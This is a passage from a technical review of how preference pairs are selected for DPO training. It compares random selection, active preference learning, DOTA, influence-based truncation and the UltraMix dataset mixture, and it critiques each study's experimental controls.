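*AMPO* (2025) seeks coverage by clustering instead. It samples many answers to a prompt, scores and embeds them, and selects a small set that covers both the extremes of reward and the distinct clusters of meaning. The training loss then contrasts groups of good and bad answers. The paper compares several ways of choosing the set, from taking the lowest-scoring answers to applying a rule derived from expected reward. It also proves that, under its assumptions, covering the clusters with a k-medoids approach can be an optimal way to choose rejected answers. K-medoids represents each cluster by its most central member,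 so it is less likely to pick an outlier than selection by determinant, although *AMPO* also deliberately includes reward extremes.

Both methods work within a single prompt. They can make that prompt's comparisons more varied, but they don't select which prompts to train on. The findings of Pan and colleagues also suggest that changing the rejected outputs alone may bring only modest gains.

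## When random selection or full data does as well

Scoring and filtering pairs takes computing time, so a selection rule has to beat a random subset by enough to justify that time. In online DPO, a selection rule sometimes does worse than random selection. Throughout online DPO training, the current model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge labels some pairs of these answers, and the model trains on the labeled pairs. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, compared choosing the pairs to label at random with active preference learning, which first keeps the prompts with the highest uncertainty (the average negative log-probability of the model's sampled answers) and then keeps the pairs with the largest absolute implicit margins.

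They used four open models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and 10,000 examples each from the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of Anthropic's HH dialogues and from UltraFeedback. The judges were a weak reward model (DeBERTa), a strong one (Skywork), one trained for safety (Beaver) and three sizes of GPT-5. Every run had 625 training steps, and each figure is an average over three random seeds. The win rate is how often the judge prefers the tuned model's answers to those of the same model before DPO. The table gives the GPT-5 judges' results as percentages, with standard deviations.

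| Data | Model | Judge | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5 ± 2.9 | 78.5 ± 5.2 |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1 ± 1.2 | 66.4 ± 1.0 |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5 ± 2.2 | 65.1 ± 3.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4 ± 1.3 | 49.1 ± 1.5 |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1 ± 2.7 | 51.6 ± 1.4 |
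| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7 ± 0.1 | 49.0 ± 0.9 |

Random selection won all six comparisons. On UltraFeedback, training on the actively selected pairs changed the model's performance little, with a win rate close to 50%. Across all the judges, random selection had the higher win rate in 17 of 27 comparisons.

Active selection had its largest leads, of 18 to 23 points, in four settings where the random runs had standard deviations of about 20 points or more. In the same settings, random selection also reduced the model's average accuracy on seven general benchmarks by 9 to 12 points. With three seeds, results like these usually mean that one or two runs collapsed. In one example, Gemma's answers initially averaged 206 characters, but by step 500 all 16 sampled answers were empty. The safety judge still gave the model a win rate above 70%.

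Collapse was less common with active selection. The average loss of accuracy exceeded nine points in three of the 27 active settings, compared with six of the 27 random ones. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may stabilize fragile runs, although they write in their abstract that it doesn't prevent this kind of damage much better than random selection. Three seeds per setting are too few to tell whether active selection helps prevent collapse. Each round of labelling and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection.

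### Why fresh pairs may leave little to select

Oh and colleagues think random selection does well because a strong model's own answers are already good training material. They didn't test this explanation, but a simple calculation shows how it could work. Suppose the usefulness of pairs follows a normal distribution with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of $s$, and that a selection score correlates with usefulness at $\rho$. The 10% of pairs with the highest scores then have an average usefulness of about

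$$1 + 1.75\,\rho\,s .$$

In an old, noisy collection, $s$ might be 1, which means about one pair in six does harm. A score with a correlation of 0.3 would then raise average usefulness by about 50%. If $s$ is only 0.2, the same score raises it by about 10%, and training on a few more random pairs could easily make up the difference.

We can expect a small $s$ in online DPO for three reasons. Both answers in each pair come from the current model, whereas an old collection may contain answers it would never produce. If tuning mostly teaches a general style, as Oh and colleagues suggest, many different pairs will teach much the same thing. Finally, the same judge labels the pairs and measures the win rate, so no label is wrong by the standard used for evaluation, which removes the main argument for large margins.

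However, the results may reflect this particular rule more than selection in general. Active preference learning picks pairs with large implicit margins, and Yang, Cui and colleagues, who also used fresh answers, got worse results from such pairs than from random ones. The rule's first step also adds up log-probabilities over whole answers without dividing by length, which probably biases it towards prompts that get long answers. Oh and colleagues didn't test a rule based on diversity.

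### Choosing prompts before generating the outputs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues presented a more successful method for online training, DOTA, in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (2026). Most selection rules need a finished pair, so the model must first generate answers to every prompt in the pool. DOTA chooses the prompts first and generates answers only for those.

It rates a pair by what the paper calls preference perplexity:

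$$\text{PFP} = \log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

This is high when the model gives the rejected output a higher probability than the chosen one. It takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes these probabilities when it generates the outputs.

To predict which prompts will yield high values, DOTA generates pairs for a random 3% of the pool and uses them to train an embedding model, so that a prompt's vector resembles the vector of the whole pair. It then groups the prompts with k-means and repeatedly samples from the cluster with the highest value of

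$$\overline{\text{PFP}}_j + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_j+1}} .$$

The first term is the average PFP of the pairs generated from cluster $j$ so far. The second term is larger for clusters that DOTA has sampled less often. Here $n_j$ is the number of draws from cluster $j$, and $n$ is the number from all clusters. The factor $\alpha$ shrinks as $n$ grows. Sampling stops once DOTA has pairs for 30% of the prompts. The model trains on these pairs, and the process repeats for three rounds.

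The next table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, averaged over three runs. Compute is in units of $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations. The nine benchmarks have fixed answers and test knowledge, mathematics and coding.

| Training pairs | Compute | Nine benchmarks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 30% | 5.8 | 39.25 | 57.21 |
| Largest implicit margins, 30% | 10.9 | 39.58 | 58.32 |
| BeeS, 30% | 11.3 | 41.56 | 59.97 |
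| Highest PFP, 30% | 10.8 | 42.74 | 61.77 |
| DOTA, 30% | 6.0 | 42.79 | 61.88 |
| Full data | 19.8 | 42.43 | 61.95 |

DOTA matched full-data training at less than a third of the cost. About two thirds of the saving comes from training on fewer pairs, which lowers the cost from 19.8 to 10.8. The rest comes from not generating answers to the prompts it doesn't select. BeeS can't skip that step because it has to see every pair before choosing.

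This is consistent with the results of Oh and colleagues. In their experiment, the rule most like this one, which keeps the pairs with the largest implicit margins, beat random selection by only 0.3 points on the nine benchmarks and 1.1 on open-ended tasks. In both experiments, then, large implicit margins were a poor guide to which fresh pairs to use. DOTA beat random selection by 3.5 points on the nine benchmarks, but it looks for pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order.

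Zhang and colleagues' explanation for DOTA's success is less convincing than the results. They keep the reference model close to the tuned one, so the DPO weight stays near 0.5 for every pair. They then claim that pairs with a higher PFP have larger gradients. But the gradient depends on how quickly PFP changes with the model's parameters, and a high PFP doesn't guarantee that it changes quickly.

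PFP also depends on the lengths of the answers. Suppose every token has a log-probability of −1, the chosen answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100. PFP is then 200, although both answers have the same log-probability per token. DOTA will therefore tend to choose prompts for which the longer answer is preferred. This tendency matters less on benchmarks with fixed answers than on open-ended tasks.

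The experiment gives no clear evidence that diversity improved the model. DOTA did about as well as simply taking the pairs with the highest PFP, so the clusters mainly saved computing time. The bonus for neglected clusters may also be too small to matter much. With 100 clusters and 400 draws, the bonus is 0.43 for a cluster with 3 draws and 0.19 for one with 19. PFP is a difference between the log-probabilities of whole answers, so the PFP of two clusters could easily differ by more than that.

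### Does the same pair help every model?

DOTA's scores change as the model trains, whereas a proxy margin stays the same whichever model is tuned. A different team, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that no fixed score can be right for all models, because a pair that helps one may harm another. They measure the value of a pair $d$ by its influence,

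$$I(d) = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(\theta)^\top\,\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; d),$$

which is the inner product of two gradients, one for the loss on a validation set and one for the loss on the pair. If it is positive, a small training step on this pair also lowers the validation loss.

Zhang and colleagues found that pairs with medium influence worked better than those with the highest influence. They ran DPO on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs with two small models and computed every pair's influence after each of five passes over the data. At each point, they divided the pairs into thirds by influence and continued training on one third at a time. Training on the low-influence third raised the loss on 300 test pairs. Training on the high-influence third lowered it at first and then raised it. Only the middle third lowered it steadily. Their truncated influence criterion therefore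 keeps only the pairs in the middle range.

They attribute this to noise in the validation labels, which makes the highest scores unreliable. But noise alone doesn't explain the result, because if it is independent of true influence, the pairs with the highest scores are still the best on average, only by a smaller margin. A more likely cause is that influence describes the effect of a single small training step, while training takes many. The middle third may also have done well partly because it includes pairs that the model has already learned, whose gradients are too small to do much damage.

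Computing exact influence takes about ten hours for 5,000 pairs on a model with 1 billion parameters, which is too long for a large collection. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested two substitutes, the implicit margin and the loss difference. The loss difference is a pair's loss under the current model minus its loss under a copy trained on the validation set. Early in training, the correlation with influence was as high as 0.67 for the implicit margin and 0.77 for the loss difference. By the fifth pass, the implicit margin's correlation had fallen to 0.06 on the Llama model.

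This decline makes sense because a large implicit margin means something different later in training. After one pass, a pair has a large margin mainly if training on the other pairs also helped the model separate its two outputs, so the margin shows how well the pair agrees with the rest. Later, a large margin means that the model has learned the pair and that the pair's gradient has shrunk. The implicit margin is therefore a fair guide to influence only for a short time, and anyone who relies on it should recompute it as training continues.

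The final method, LossDiff-IRM, keeps pairs in the middle range of both substitutes and takes about five minutes, compared with ten hours for exact influence. Zhang and colleagues compared it with random selection and with selecting the pairs that had the largest proxy margins from a small reward model. Each subset had 52% to 64% of the 48,908 training pairs. The table gives win rates (%) on the AlpacaEval prompts against the same model before DPO.

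| Model | Random | Largest proxy margins | LossDiff-IRM | Full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.9 | 83.8 | 87.1 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.1 | 69.4 | 71.5 | 63.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 64.0 | 70.9 | 76.0 | 67.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.2 | 70.8 | 76.4 | 66.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 76.6 | 80.6 | 85.2 | 73.5 |

Random selection matched or beat the full data for three of the five models. In another test, Zhang and colleagues trained on the 12,227 validation pairs alone, which are close to a random fifth of UltraFeedback. Compared with training on the other four fifths, the results were within a point for two models, about four points better for Qwen, and three to five points worse for the other two. Much of this collection is evidently redundant, so a random subset can do as well without any scoring.

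Selecting the pairs with the largest proxy margins beat random selection on every model, by 2.7 to 7.8 points. So a fixed score can be useful for quite different models, probably because a label's reliability doesn't depend on which model trains on it. LossDiff-IRM added another 2.2 to 5.6 points. Some of this gain may come from extra information, since the method uses the 12,227 validation pairs and the researchers tuned its cutoffs on the same benchmarks. Huang and colleagues' alignment potential, which is also partly specific to the model, came within half a point of LossDiff-IRM on Qwen (71.1%) but not on Llama (80.9%).

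The evidence that one pair can help one model and harm another is indirect. LossDiff-IRM chose different pairs for different models, with more overlap between models of the same family, but random errors in the scores would also make the choices differ. A direct test would train each of two models with and without the same group of pairs. The paper's closest comparison uses a subset chosen by GPT-4's ratings, which don't depend on the model being tuned. On the AlpacaEval prompts, Llama's win rate was 2.7 points higher with this subset than with the full data, and Qwen's was unchanged. On Vicuna-Bench, Llama's was 6.6 points higher and Qwen's was 10 points lower, so the same selection rule seems to have helped one model and harmed the other. But Vicuna-Bench has only 80 prompts, so sampling error alone can be more than 5 points for each win rate.

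### Filtering and mixing open collections

Developers with several collections can also combine them. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, compared five public DPO collections and built a mixture from them. They first scored every pair with a separate reward model. In four of the collections, it gave the chosen output the higher reward in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The share was higher in the fifth, which contains only code, perhaps because a program with a syntax error is easy to recognize as worse.

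Some disagreements come from the reward model's mistakes, so a disagreement rate of 25% doesn't mean that 25% of the labels are wrong. If the labels and the reward model were wrong equally often and independently of each other, each would be wrong on about 15% of pairs.

The first version of UltraMix, Djuhera and colleagues' mixture, kept only pairs with well-written prompts that weren't very easy. The chosen output also had to get a higher reward than the rejected one, and its reward had to be above the bottom quarter for its collection (the bottom 80% for the code collection). After removing duplicates, they had 170,000 pairs. The filters had left too few information-seeking and reasoning prompts, and the model tuned on this mixture was weaker at coding and following instructions. They therefore added 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code, and then 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning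 pairs with slightly worse prompts. The table gives average scores on 14 benchmarks.

| Training pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| UltraMix, 170,000 pairs | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| UltraMix, 190,000 pairs | 56.0 | 62.1 |

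The final mixture is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, the best single collection, but beat it on all eight models tested, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. The first mixture, chosen with strict filters on quality and reward, was only about as good as TuluDPO and did slightly worse on two of the eight. Most of the gain appeared after the researchers restored the balance of tasks, which is some evidence for diversity in the sense of covering the right kinds of prompt.

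The study by Djuhera and colleagues provides little evidence about large margins, because its filters use only the sign of the proxy margin. Its main comparison also has no random control. It compares a mixture of five collections with each collection on its own, so mixing alone could explain part of the gain. A random 190,000 pairs from the combined pool would have separated the effect of mixing from that of filtering. The researchers also revised the recipe after seeing results on the same benchmarks, which probably inflates the final version's scores a little.

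### What a fair comparison needs

The first requirement is comparable training. If every run makes two passes over its data, a 10% subset gets a tenth of the steps. If every run has the same number of steps, the model sees each pair in the subset ten times as often. Neither arrangement is neutral, so it is best to tune the number of steps and the learning rate separately for each dataset being compared, with the same number of attempts for each and on prompts that aren't in the final test. These settings can change the result. FiFA used a learning rate ten times as high for its selected pairs as for the full data, and EigDiff's subset matched the full data only when trained for as many steps.

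Several random draws are also necessary. Suppose repeated runs of the same method have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which is typical of the GPT-5 results above. The difference between two methods then has a standard error of about 3.5 points with one run each, and 2 points with three runs each. Many of the reported gains from selection are smaller than that. DOG-DPO's lead over random selection is much larger, but it comes from only one seed.

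The judge should be independent of the reward that selected the pairs, and ideally also of the one that labelled them. The table below shows how far each of the four studies meets these requirements.

| Study | Training in each arm | Random baseline | Judge independent of the selecting reward | Scoring cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | Equal steps, same learning rate | Three seeds | Yes, but the labelling judge also measures the win rate | Reported, about 20 times the time per round |
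| Zhang and colleagues, truncated influence | Equal passes, same learning rate | One result per setting | Yes | Selection time reported separately |
| Djuhera and colleagues | Same settings, unequal amounts of data | None in the main comparison | Yes, standard benchmarks | Left out of the size comparison |
| Zhang and colleagues, DOTA | Same learning rate, more data in the full run | Three runs | Yes, on the nine benchmarks | Included in the total |

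None of the four studies tuned the learning rate separately for each arm. This affects the comparisons with random selection less than those with the full data, because the selected and random subsets are the same size. Oh and colleagues come closest to a controlled test of selected against random pairs, and DOTA reports costs most completely.

How much the scoring time matters depends on whether a reward model or people label the pairs. With a reward model, a fair test would let random selection use the time it saves on more pairs, which would allow about 20 times as many rounds in the experiments by Oh and colleagues. With human labellers, the extra three minutes of computing per round are trivial. At the $0.67 per label that Lee and colleagues estimate, even 64 labels would cost about $43, so a selection rule that reliably saved a tenth of the labels could be worth having.
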